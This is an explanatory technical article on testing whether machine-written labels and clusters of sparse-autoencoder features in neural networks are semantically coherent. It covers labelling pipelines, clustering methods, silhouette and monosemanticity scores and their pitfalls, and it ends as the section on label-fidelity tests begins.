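# Testing whether machine-written labels for neural network features are semantically coherent

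## Features, labels, clusters and what coherence means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its output. A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and transforms that vector layer by layer to predict the next token. Researchers want to use these vectors to identify which concepts the model is representing at each step. Single neurons, the network's basic units, are a poor guide to these concepts because most of them are active in several unrelated contexts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others.

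Much of the field therefore works with directions instead of neurons. A feature is one such direction, treated as a candidate concept. Researchers usually split a network's activity into thousands or millions of features, have a language model write a short label for each, and group features that seem to share a meaning into clusters. Any conclusion drawn from "the Texas cluster" then depends on its features belonging together. This can be tested, but a sensible test depends on how the features, labels and clusters were made, because each step can go wrong independently.

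### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their version fits in two equations. For an activation vector $x$ and a dictionary of $F$ features, the encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

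$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_{i} \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

The dot product measures how far $x$ points in the direction that feature $i$ detects, $b^{enc}_i$ shifts the threshold, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The resulting list $f_1(x), \dots, f_F(x)$ is the sparse code, and nearly all of its entries are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_{i}$$

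Here $W^{dec}_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total activity of the code. The penalty makes the code sparse. Some SAEs instead keep only the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero.

The training objective rewards accurate rebuilding and few active units but has no term for meaning, so the finding that features pick out what a person would call concepts is empirical and not guaranteed by training. Each feature also has two directions, one for detecting (the encoder vector) and one for rebuilding (the decoder vector), and these can differ. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean cosine similarity between them of only 0.57 in one dictionary, where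 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Comparisons between features normally use the decoder vectors.

The best-known feature from Claude 3 Sonnet is for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, in several languages and in images, though the SAE was trained only on text. It activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. When Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand, the neurons were clearly harder to interpret.

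People cannot inspect many more features than that by hand. The three dictionaries in the Claude study had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. Spending one minute on each live feature would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years, for a single layer of a single model. Public collections now cover far more than one layer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* splits the company's Gemma models into millions of features, and the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes SAEs for every layer and sublayer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

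### How a feature gets its label

Language models therefore read the examples and write the labels. The open-source pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) is typical. It runs the model under study over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it picks 40 activating examples, each a snippet of 32 tokens. One feature is active in snippets such as "will return to about its", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The pipeline then prompts a second model, the explainer (here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct), to summarise what the snippets have in common. The prompt puts the active tokens between markers and lists the strength of each activation underneath. The explainer's summary becomes the feature's label. For this feature, it was "Prepositions and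 verbs denoting directional movement or change", followed by a remark that they often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

The prompt requires the explainer to end with a label and allows it to omit uninformative examples. The explainer will therefore produce a label whether or not the examples have anything in common, which is one reason the label's existence is weak evidence of coherence.

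The choice of examples also shapes the label a good deal. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is active on text about food, often leftovers. From the most strongly activating examples, the explainer produced a label about food, and a judge who had only this label could tell activating from non-activating texts with 89% accuracy. When the examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, the explainer lost the thread and wrote about tokens near prepositions and articles that signal possession or quantity. With that label the judge got 54% right, hardly better than a coin. Same feature, same explainer. (How to score single labels properly is a subject of its own.)

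### Why group features at all

One reason is feature splitting. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a feature of the smaller dictionary often splits into several more specific ones. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the largest. O'Neill and colleagues found the same pattern with astronomy papers. All three of their dictionaries have a feature for periodicity, but only the largest has one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, a type of active galaxy. How finely a dictionary divides a concept therefore depends on its size, which the researcher chooses, and someone who wants everything the model represents about San Francisco has to combine the split features. Newer designs reduce the problem. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries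 of increasing size inside one autoencoder, so that the early features stay general. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they split features substantially less than other designs on a standard benchmark, but do not fully fix the defects of SAEs.

Another reason is easier navigation. Templeton and colleagues list exploring millions of features among the problems they did not solve, and a map with regions is easier to search than a list.

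Circuit diagrams create the most pressing need to group features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from one prompt to one output. Most nodes are features, and the edges show how strongly one node drives another. These graphs are nearly unreadable until someone merges nodes with similar roles into "supernodes". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts the time needed to annotate one graph fully by hand at one to two researcher-hours. The graphs in that paper had 40 to 80 features after heavy pruning and around 585 after lighter pruning.

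### Four ways of grouping

**Decoder similarity** groups features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions. The simplest method lists a feature's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further out and tourist regions on other continents further still. Density-based clustering algorithms extend the idea to a whole dictionary by looking for crowded regions. However, a feature's nearest neighbour can still be very different from it. When O'Neill and colleagues matched the features of a larger dictionary to those of a smaller one, the feature for Luminous Blue Variables (a kind of massive star) was matched with features for Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models, which belong to cosmology, and Lyman Break Galaxies. Both were highly dissimilar to it and to each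 other. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the acronyms LBV, LTB and LBG led to the matches.

**Joint activity.** This approach counts how often features are active on the same token and ignores their directions. In a summer 2024 project, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured the strength of the link between two features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. They then deleted weak links until no connected group had more than 200 features. One of the resulting clusters contained features for days of the week. Another, in Gemma-2-2B, is active on the word "of" in phrases of quantity. One of its features is active in every such phrase, and others are specific to "one of", "some of" and "all of". A phrase like "many of" activates a mixture of the "some of" and "all of" features. Features in such a cluster complement each other and are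 not near-synonyms. The clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionaries grew.

**Similar causal role.** A feature's causes and its effects on the output may matter more than the texts on which it is active. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes two profiles for each unit: how much each prompt token contributes to its activation, and how much it raises or lowers each candidate for the next token. Two units count as similar only if both profiles agree, so the method separates units that have the same triggers but opposite effects. The test case uses neurons, though the method also accepts SAE features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model retrieves Texas as an intermediate step to Austin. The diagram has separate groups for "Texas" and "say Austin", although both could well be active on the same text about Texas.

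**Similar labels.** The easiest approach is to group features whose labels are similar, but any fault in the labels then carries over to the clusters. Patel and colleagues give the labels to a language model and ask it to group them into supernodes. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, combine this approach with the previous one by assigning each feature a role and a name, such as "Say (Austin)", and merging features that share both.

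These methods define "belonging together" differently, so there is no reason to expect them to return the same clusters, and there is some evidence that they do not. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examined colours, days and temperature, concepts whose values are each covered by several features together, and took the top three features for each concept. Two measures of joint activity separated the groups most cleanly: the probability that one feature is active given that another is, and a statistical model of pairwise couplings. Decoder similarity and the plain correlation of activation strengths both failed to recover the groups. Nine features are a small sample, however, and the Golden Gate neighbourhood shows that decoder similarity can work well elsewhere.

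### Feature families in scientific papers

The 2024 study by O'Neill and colleagues shows a complete pipeline at a manageable size. They studied text embeddings, the vectors with which an OpenAI model summarises a document, rather than the inside of a language model. They used about 272,000 abstracts in astrophysics and 153,000 in machine learning, and trained a separate set of SAEs for each field, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 9,216 features in the main analysis. GPT-4o wrote a label of at most eight words for each feature, based on the five abstracts that activated it most and some that did not activate it. A smaller model then used the label to predict which other abstracts would activate the feature.

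A feature family, in their sense, is a broad parent feature with several narrower children inside the same dictionary. (Splitting, by contrast, is a relation between dictionaries of different sizes.) To find families, they first discard every feature whose label predicts poorly. For each remaining pair they count the abstracts on which both features are active and divide by the frequency of one of them:

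$$C^{norm}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i + \epsilon}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the joint count, $f_i$ the number of abstracts that activate feature $i$, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Links below 0.1 drop out. From the rest they build a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop, and they point each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. A family is whatever one can reach from a starting node by following the arrows. Then they remove the parents and repeat, three rounds in all, and delete families that largely duplicate others.

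One family from the astronomy abstracts concerns machine learning and includes deep learning, transformers, generative adversarial networks, Gaussian processes and regression analysis. These share a parent because they are all machine-learning methods, but an astronomy abstract would rarely mention two of them at once. Consistent with this, a child in the smallest astronomy dictionary was active together with its parent about eleven times as often as with another child. In the machine-learning dictionaries, the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5.

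O'Neill and colleagues also tested whole families. GPT-4o read the members' labels, wrote one "superfeature" label for the family, and predicted which test abstracts would activate its members. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 when perfect. A typical family scored 0.86 in the smallest astronomy dictionary and 0.73 in the smallest machine-learning dictionary. Depending on the dictionary, only 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family that passed their threshold for a clean family, and they judged the worst families to be "mostly spurious".

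### Three questions that "coherence" covers

Researchers call a feature monosemantic if the examples that activate it share a meaning. Label fidelity is whether a label predicts when its feature is active, and cluster coherence is whether a cluster's members share one meaning that non-members lack. Papers use "coherent" or "interpretable" for all three properties, so a good result on one can be mistaken for evidence of the others.

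A feature that Paulo and colleagues describe shows why that fails. It is active on buffers (buffer zones, cushions, chemical buffers) and also on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the heroine of a television series. The examples share a run of letters but no single meaning, so the feature is not monosemantic. Yet when the explainer saw examples from the whole range of activations, it wrote a label listing both kinds, and a judge using that label recognised activating texts with 93% accuracy. The label therefore has high fidelity even though the feature is not coherent. When the explainer saw only the strongest examples, it wrote a label about the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects. That label names a single clear meaning, but the judge's accuracy with it was lower, at 74%.

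Suppose an algorithm clusters this feature with two others, one for demilitarised zones and one for shock absorbers. A judge who reads only the label about buffers will accept the cluster, because the label doesn't mention Buffy, while a judge who reads the activating examples may well reject the feature. Neither has misread the material they were given.

Features can also belong together when their labels don't suggest it. The food feature with the useless label about prepositions would still belong in a cluster with features for recipes and restaurant meals, because a bad label doesn't change what a feature is active on. Anyone relying on the labels would miss the connection. Good labels don't guarantee a coherent cluster either. O'Neill and colleagues included a feature in their families only if its label predicted its activity with an F1 score and a correlation of at least 0.8, but some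 of the families were still spurious.

The clause about outsiders in the definition of cluster coherence is easy to forget. In a dictionary trained only on astronomy abstracts, almost any handful of features will have astronomy in common, so a judge who asks only whether the members share a theme will rate a random set of features as coherent.

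## Measuring coherence by distance

The quickest test of a cluster represents each feature by a vector and checks whether the cluster's members lie closer to one another than to outsiders. A computer can do this for thousands of clusters in minutes. The test doesn't use the labels, so the result isn't affected by how well a language model wrote them. However, the choice of vectors matters a great deal. The same score can indicate a tight cluster in one vector space and be typical of two random features in another.

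### Mean pairwise cosine and silhouette

The simplest score is the mean pairwise cosine, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of members. For a cluster $C$ of $n$ features with vectors $w_i$ it is

$$\mathrm{sim}(C) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

The mean cosine similarity within a group is 1 if all members point the same way and 0 if they are all at right angles to each other. It ignores features outside the group, so it needs a comparison. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) computes it for the decoder vectors of features that respond to a single token, then divides by the same average for the other active features of that layer. A ratio above 1 means that the single-token features are more tightly packed. Such ratios are unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, so the difference between the two averages is safer. For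 example, mean cosines of 0.02 and 0.005 give a ratio of 4, although both groups are practically at right angles.

The silhouette score has the comparison built in. For each feature $i$, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other members of its cluster and $b_i$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The value runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the feature is closer to its own cluster than to the neighbouring one, and negative if it is closer to the neighbour. The cluster's score is the average of its members' values.

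Suppose a cluster contains features for recipes, leftovers and restaurant meals. The cosine is 0.6 between recipes and leftovers, 0.5 between recipes and restaurant meals, and 0.4 between leftovers and restaurant meals, so the mean pairwise cosine is 0.5. Each feature has a mean cosine of 0.2 to the nearest other cluster. With distance equal to one minus cosine, this gives:

| Feature | Mean cosine to the other two | $a_i$ | $b_i$ | Silhouette |
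|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.4375 |
| Leftovers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| Restaurant meals | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.3125 |

The mean silhouette is 0.375. If the neighbouring cluster were closer, so that each feature had a mean cosine of 0.5 to it, the silhouettes would fall to 0.1, 0 and −0.09, which average almost zero. The mean pairwise cosine within the cluster would still be 0.5.

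That drop is usually desirable, because a coherent cluster needs a meaning that features outside it lack. But it can mislead when an algorithm splits a good cluster in two. Each half then has the other as its nearest neighbour, so both get a poor silhouette even though neither contains a feature that doesn't belong. A common rule of thumb treats an average silhouette above 0.7 as strong, above 0.5 as reasonable and above 0.25 as weak. High values are hard to reach with feature vectors, however, because distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows.

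### What closeness means in each space

Two features are close in decoder space if they push the reconstructed activation in similar directions. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) clusters decoder vectors because they show which features write into similar parts of activation space. The encoder, however, determines when a feature is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can learn a correct decoder vector for a feature that the encoder almost never places among the $k$ active ones. Such a feature can be in the middle of a cluster and still contribute almost nothing to the SAE's reconstructions.

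Features can also be related in meaning without their decoder vectors being close. For example, seven features for the days of the week might have unit decoder vectors spaced evenly around a circle. The squared length of a sum of $n$ unit vectors is $n + n(n-1)\,\mathrm{sim}(C)$, where $\mathrm{sim}(C)$ is the mean pairwise cosine. These seven vectors sum to zero, so their mean pairwise cosine is −1/6, which is lower than a random set would score. *Finding Belief Geometries* avoids this problem by searching for groups that span a common low-dimensional subspace, such as the plane of that circle, instead of groups that cluster around one direction.

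A feature's activation pattern is the list of its activations over many tokens or documents. Two features are close by this measure if they are active together. The distance depends on the size of the text window, because features for "theorem" and "integral" may never be active on the same token but often be active in the same document. Alternative features look unrelated by this measure. For example, the machine-learning methods in the astronomy abstracts share a parent but seldom appear in the same abstract.

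A third option is to pass each feature's activating examples through an embedding model. Two features are then close if the model gives their examples similar embeddings, even if the features are never active together. The last option is to compare attribution profiles, which describe what causes a unit to be active and how it affects the output. Two units are close by this measure if they have the same role on the prompts under study, so units that are interchangeable in questions about state capitals may have nothing in common on other prompts.

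### Scoring a feature by the images that activate it

The best-developed scores of this type come from work on images, where each activating example has a natural embedding. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the monosemanticity score. It is a mean pairwise cosine over images, in which strongly activating images count for more. In the version that Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, use, the score of feature $f$ on a set of images $D$ is

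$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{x,y \in D} \tilde{a}_f(x)\,\tilde{a}_f(y)\,\cos(e(x), e(y))}{\sum_{x,y \in D} \tilde{a}_f(x)\,\tilde{a}_f(y)}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, and $\tilde{a}_f(x)$ is the feature's activation on it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a feature has activation 1 on two photographs of koalas and 0.5 on a teddy bear. The koala embeddings have cosine similarity 0.9 with each other and 0.3 with the bear's. The pair of koalas has weight 1 and each mixed pair has weight 0.5, so the score over distinct pairs is (0.9 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for an unweighted average.

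The formula that Pach and colleagues print divides by the total number of image pairs, $N(N-1)$, instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, a feature that is active only on koalas would score close to zero in any varied collection, because nearly all pairs have weight zero. Yet their koala feature scores 0.9, which only makes sense if the denominator is the sum of the weights. Reimplementations should therefore divide by that sum.

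Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. They took the embeddings $e(x)$ from DINOv2, a model that learned from images alone. The best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01 at every layer tested. The best feature in a standard SAE of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer.

They also checked the score against human judgment. In each of 1,000 questions, online workers chose the more uniform of two sets of images. The majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1. The score is therefore good at distinguishing a koala feature from one with unrelated images, but close to useless for ranking two features with similar scores.

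Monosemanticity is a property of one feature. To get a score for a group, Grandien and colleagues first summarise each feature by the average embedding of its 20 most strongly activating images, weighted by activation:

$$\bar{e}_f = \frac{\sum_{x \in \mathrm{Top}_{20}(f)} a_f(x)\, e(x)}{\sum_{x \in \mathrm{Top}_{20}(f)} a_f(x)}$$

The sibling similarity score of a parent $p$ with children $\mathcal{C}(p)$ is then the mean pairwise cosine of these averages:

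$$s_{ss}(p) = \frac{2}{|\mathcal{C}(p)|\,(|\mathcal{C}(p)|-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\bar{e}_{i}, \bar{e}_{j})$$

Nothing in the formula requires a hierarchy, and one can apply it to any cluster with at least two members.

### What the concept-hierarchy study found

Grandien and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs for images learn sensible hierarchies, such as "tennis" above "tennis racket" and "tennis serve". They compared a plain TopK SAE, which keeps the 64 largest activations, with five designs that impose structure, including two kinds of Matryoshka SAE and an "H-SAE" with a fixed hierarchy of 361 parent features with 16 children each. Each SAE had about 6,140 features. The SAEs worked on three image representations: CLIP, DINOv2 and an internal layer of Google's Gemma-4 E2B.

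For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 captioned web images to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to evaluate them. Except in the H-SAE, feature A became a parent of feature B if A was active in at least 90% of the cases where B was active, weighted by activation strength. They then removed small fragments and features with implausibly many children.

On CLIP, the plain SAE produced 225 parent groups with an average of 13 children, covering about a third of its features. Nearly all had only two levels. The Matryoshka SAE that nests sparsity levels produced 1,372 smaller groups and put more than a thousand features on the third level or deeper. One of its hierarchies has a general bird feature above various kinds of bird, with chickens further divided into roosters, hens and eggs. (Angels are also among the birds, presumably because of the wings.)

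The plain SAE did well on sibling similarity and on "hierarchical abstractness", the share of parent–child pairs in which the child has the higher monosemanticity score. As a check, Grandien and colleagues computed the same scores for the human-made hierarchy of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Abstractness was 0.94 and sibling similarity 0.86, so both scores are high for a hierarchy known to be sensible.

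The problem was how strongly the features were active. In the familiar, hard form of feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one. If the vector for "tennis racket" already contains the tennis direction, the SAE can use one fewer active unit by leaving the "tennis" feature off whenever a picture contains a racket. The study also describes a soft form, in which both features are active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. The 90% rule excludes most hard absorption from the hierarchies, yet the plain SAE still had poorly matched parent and child activations. Matryoshka designs reduced the hard form but not the soft one. Every design had many groups in which parent and child activations were negatively correlated.

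Absorption is a problem for any coherence measure that relies on joint activity. Sibling features in the plain SAE on CLIP had similar images, but on average only 2.4% of the images that activated at least one sibling in a pair activated both. Clustering by joint activity would therefore separate features that clustering by image embeddings would group together. The difference is partly due to the training objective, which pushes the SAE to use few units.

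### Scoring clusters in the space that produced them

ADAG, a system from Arora and colleagues, groups units by attribution profile. For each prompt, it computes two cosine similarities between a pair of units, $A$ for the input half of their profiles and $B$ for the output half. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, $2AB/(A+B)$. If $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.1$, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. ADAG averages the harmonic means over all prompts in which both units appear, then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and cuts the network where the links are weak. The researcher chooses the number of clusters.

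Arora and colleagues judged the clusters by silhouette, using the cosine similarity of the same profiles. They also reported how unevenly sized the clusters were and how many pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output. With 64 clusters on the state-capital questions, some of the results were:

| Method | Mean silhouette | Variation in cluster size | Opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
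| Harmonic mean, normalised (the chosen method) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero, unnormalised | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |
| Spectral clustering (RBF) on the joined profiles | −0.18 | 7.12 | 22.5% |

The researchers had good reason not to choose the method with the best silhouette score in this comparison, because its clusters were far more uneven and mixed units with opposite effects. The chosen method's score of 0.19 is low by the usual rule of thumb, and it was only 0.07 with 16 clusters.

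Even these modest values probably overstate coherence. A clustering algorithm groups items that are close together, so a good score computed from the same similarities on the same data is partly a result of the clustering itself. The algorithm would produce groups even if the data had no natural ones.

The effect can be large even when the data has no clusters. If points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and split at the middle, the mean silhouette of the two halves is about 0.63, which counts as reasonable under the rule of thumb. If the same points are assigned to two groups at random, it is about zero. The 0.63 comes entirely from choosing the groups by position and then scoring them by position. The effect is usually smaller in many dimensions, but it always raises the score. It also biases comparisons between methods. The k-means baseline in the table forms groups from the joined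 profiles, while the methods above it use the same kind of prompt-by-prompt similarity that the silhouette is meant to capture, so part of their lead may come from that overlap.

Testing on separate data helps only partly. Grandien and colleagues built and evaluated their hierarchies on different images, which prevents chance patterns in one sample from inflating the score. But they selected parent–child pairs for being active together, so the pairs will also be active together on new images. They acknowledge that their construction directly controls how often a child's activity implies the parent's. This rate fell substantially when they built the hierarchies from a version of cosine similarity instead.

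A better remedy is to score the clusters on something the algorithm did not use, which Arora and colleagues did by switching clusters off. For the question about the state containing Dallas, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of about 96%. Switching off the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 53% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22%, while switching off a cluster labelled "Iowa Cedar Rapids" hardly changed the probability of "Austin". This is better evidence that the Dallas cluster has a distinct role than a silhouette of 0.19. The test is not fully independent, because the profiles already contain an estimate of each unit's effect on the output, but that estimate could have been wrong.

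### How far geometry and joint activity agree

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, first released in 2024, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) also clustered features in one space and tested the clusters in another. They took an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ran 50,000 documents through the model. They counted two features as occurring together if both were active within the same block of 256 tokens. They then used these counts, without the decoder vectors, to group the features into clusters they called lobes.

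They tried five measures of joint activity. The one that best matched the geometry was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{N\,n_{ij} - n_i\,n_j}{\sqrt{n_i\,(N-n_i)\;n_j\,(N-n_j)}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of blocks, $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of blocks in which features $i$ and $j$ are active, and $n_{ij}$ is the number in which both are active. Unlike a plain count, phi is zero when two frequent features overlap only as often as chance predicts.

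With two lobes, one contained features mostly active on code and mathematics, and the other contained features for English text. With three lobes, the English features split roughly into those for short messages and dialogue and those for scientific papers. Li and colleagues then tested whether the lobes were also regions of decoder space. They clustered the same features by decoder similarity and computed the adjusted mutual information between the two clusterings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. The result was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled cluster labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of a classifier given random vectors.

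These numbers establish that the link is real, but they don't measure its strength. Across 16,000 features, shuffled labels give almost the same value every time, so the standard deviation is tiny. If it were 0.0001, a lead of 954 standard deviations would correspond to an adjusted mutual information of less than 0.1, which is a weak overlap. Shuffling is also a weak baseline, because any connection at all between geometry and joint activity will produce a higher score.

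The agreement is clearest for broad subject areas, as one would expect from blocks of 256 tokens. Individual pairs of features with similar decoder vectors also tended to have higher phi coefficients, though less so in layer 0 than in layer 12. But decoder distance may still fail to pick out a small family of features inside one lobe, as it did for the colour, day and temperature features mentioned earlier. Agreement on a distinction as broad as code versus English is of little help in judging a cluster of five features.

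### When everything looks similar

In many embedding spaces the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so any two have a high cosine similarity. In the concept-hierarchy study, the average cosine similarity between two features of the plain SAE, each summarised by its 20 top images, was 0.61 on CLIP and 0.64 on Gemma-4, but 0.03 on DINOv2. A similarity of 0.6 between sibling features is therefore no better than chance on CLIP, though it would be far above chance on DINOv2.

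The arithmetic is simple if all vectors share one common direction. Let $c$ be the fraction of each vector's squared length that lies along it. A pair whose remaining parts have cosine $r$ then has an overall cosine of

$$r' = c + (1-c)\,r$$

With $c = 0.6$, the pairwise cosines of the three food features from the worked example rise from 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.76. Their mean rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although the features are no more alike. The cosine to the neighbouring cluster also rises, from 0.2 to 0.68. All distances shrink by the same factor, so the silhouette stays at 0.375. This is a good reason to prefer the silhouette, or to subtract the average vector before computing cosines.

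Li and colleagues found that the decoder vectors of their SAE vary much more in some directions than in others, most strongly in the middle layers. Some of the directions that dominate distances are unrelated to meaning. In the first-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B, the main difference between words was their length. The vector from Austria to Vienna was expected to be parallel to the vector from Switzerland to Bern, but the length of the word "Switzerland" spoiled the match. Silhouette scores don't reveal this problem, because a cluster of long words really is separate from a cluster of short ones.

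Averaging makes the cone worse for the sibling similarity score. Suppose that two unrelated images typically have cosine $c$, and that two features each respond to 20 images with nothing in common. By the formula for the length of a sum, the averages of the two sets have cosine

$$\frac{20c}{1 + 19c}$$

On DINOv2, where $c$ is about 0.01, this gives 0.17. For $c = 0.45$, roughly the level on CLIP, it gives 0.94. The differences between individual images cancel out. This leaves the average image, which is the same for every feature, so two meaningless features look almost identical.

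This appears to happen in practice. The H-SAE's child features mostly had no recognisable theme, and its random pairs had the highest similarity of any design, 0.85 on CLIP. Grandien and colleagues judged another SAE's CLIP hierarchy to lack semantic meaning, yet its sibling similarity was 0.80, not far below the 0.86 of the real ImageNet hierarchy. Sibling similarity is worth computing only after checking that the individual features are coherent.

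### The embedding model's own idea of similarity

Scores that use embeddings of activating examples also depend on which examples the embedding model places close together. In one of the hierarchies on CLIP, the parent feature "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which places very different pictures close together if they share a word. They also used CLIP's own embeddings to score the SAEs trained on CLIP, so such a group will tend to score well. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, would probably place billiard tables and swimming pools far apart, giving the same group a low score.

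"Pool" is a finding about CLIP if the question is how CLIP organises images, but a mistake if the goal is clusters that a person would accept as one concept. Using an outside embedding model avoids judging the model under study by its own standards, but it substitutes another model's standards. The same problem arises with text, as the mismatched astronomical acronyms suggest. It takes little work to compute the score with two embedding models that were trained differently and inspect the clusters on which they disagree.

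### Why narrow concepts score higher

The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues read as a measure of semantic clarity, also measures quite reliably how narrow a feature is. A feature for koalas and a feature for animals may both be coherent, but the koala feature will score higher because the pictures that activate it look more alike. Grandien and colleagues use the score to measure how specific a feature is for this reason. In the ImageNet hierarchy, where every category has a clear meaning, the child category scored higher than its parent in 94% of cases.

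Differences in SAE width complicate comparisons of these scores. Pach and colleagues found that wider SAEs have better top scores, up to 1.00 for SAEs 64 times as wide as the layer they explain. But wider SAEs also split features into more specific ones, which would raise the scores even if no feature became any cleaner. A score of 1.00 is only possible if the activating images have practically identical embeddings, which suggests near-duplicates more than a shared concept.

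A low score is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a feature is broad or that it is noise. The H-SAE's children scored lower than their parents, and on inspection many had no clear meaning, even though they would count as more general under the abstractness score.

The same bias affects clusters, most strongly when their features are copies of each other. Five features that all respond to the same thing have a mean pairwise cosine near 1 in almost any space, while a useful cluster of distinct but related features scores lower. The Matryoshka SAE with the deepest hierarchies had the highest sibling similarity on CLIP, but about 1,700 of its features overlapped so much with their closest sibling that they were potentially redundant.

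Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, looked for such duplicates in decoder space across hundreds of SAEs for language models. They report that in some SAEs the features that contribute most to the total activation are also more redundant and less interpretable. A high cosine may therefore be the weakest evidence of coherence for the features most likely to appear in a circuit diagram. Reporting how much the members' activity overlaps alongside any similarity score helps make copies visible. It also helps to compare a cluster only with null clusters whose features are about equally broad, because a group of animal features will always score lower than a group of koala features.

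## Checking each label against its feature

A label-based measure uses labels to represent features, so every bad label adds error to the coherence score. If each label in a cluster of six has a 75% chance of being right, independently of the others, all six will be right only 18% of the time. A wrong label lowers the score by making a good cluster look mixed, while a vague label raises it by making a mixed cluster look coherent, especially when many distinct features carry the same label (a descriptive collision). The score alone can't be used to tell which has happened, so we need to know the fidelity of each label first.

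### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The three standard tests all give a judge the label and some text, and compare the judge's guesses with the feature's real activity. They differ in what the judge has to guess.

**Simulation** is the oldest. Researchers first used it on labels for the neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The judge reads the label and a snippet, then predicts for every token $t$ how strongly the feature is active. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

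$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

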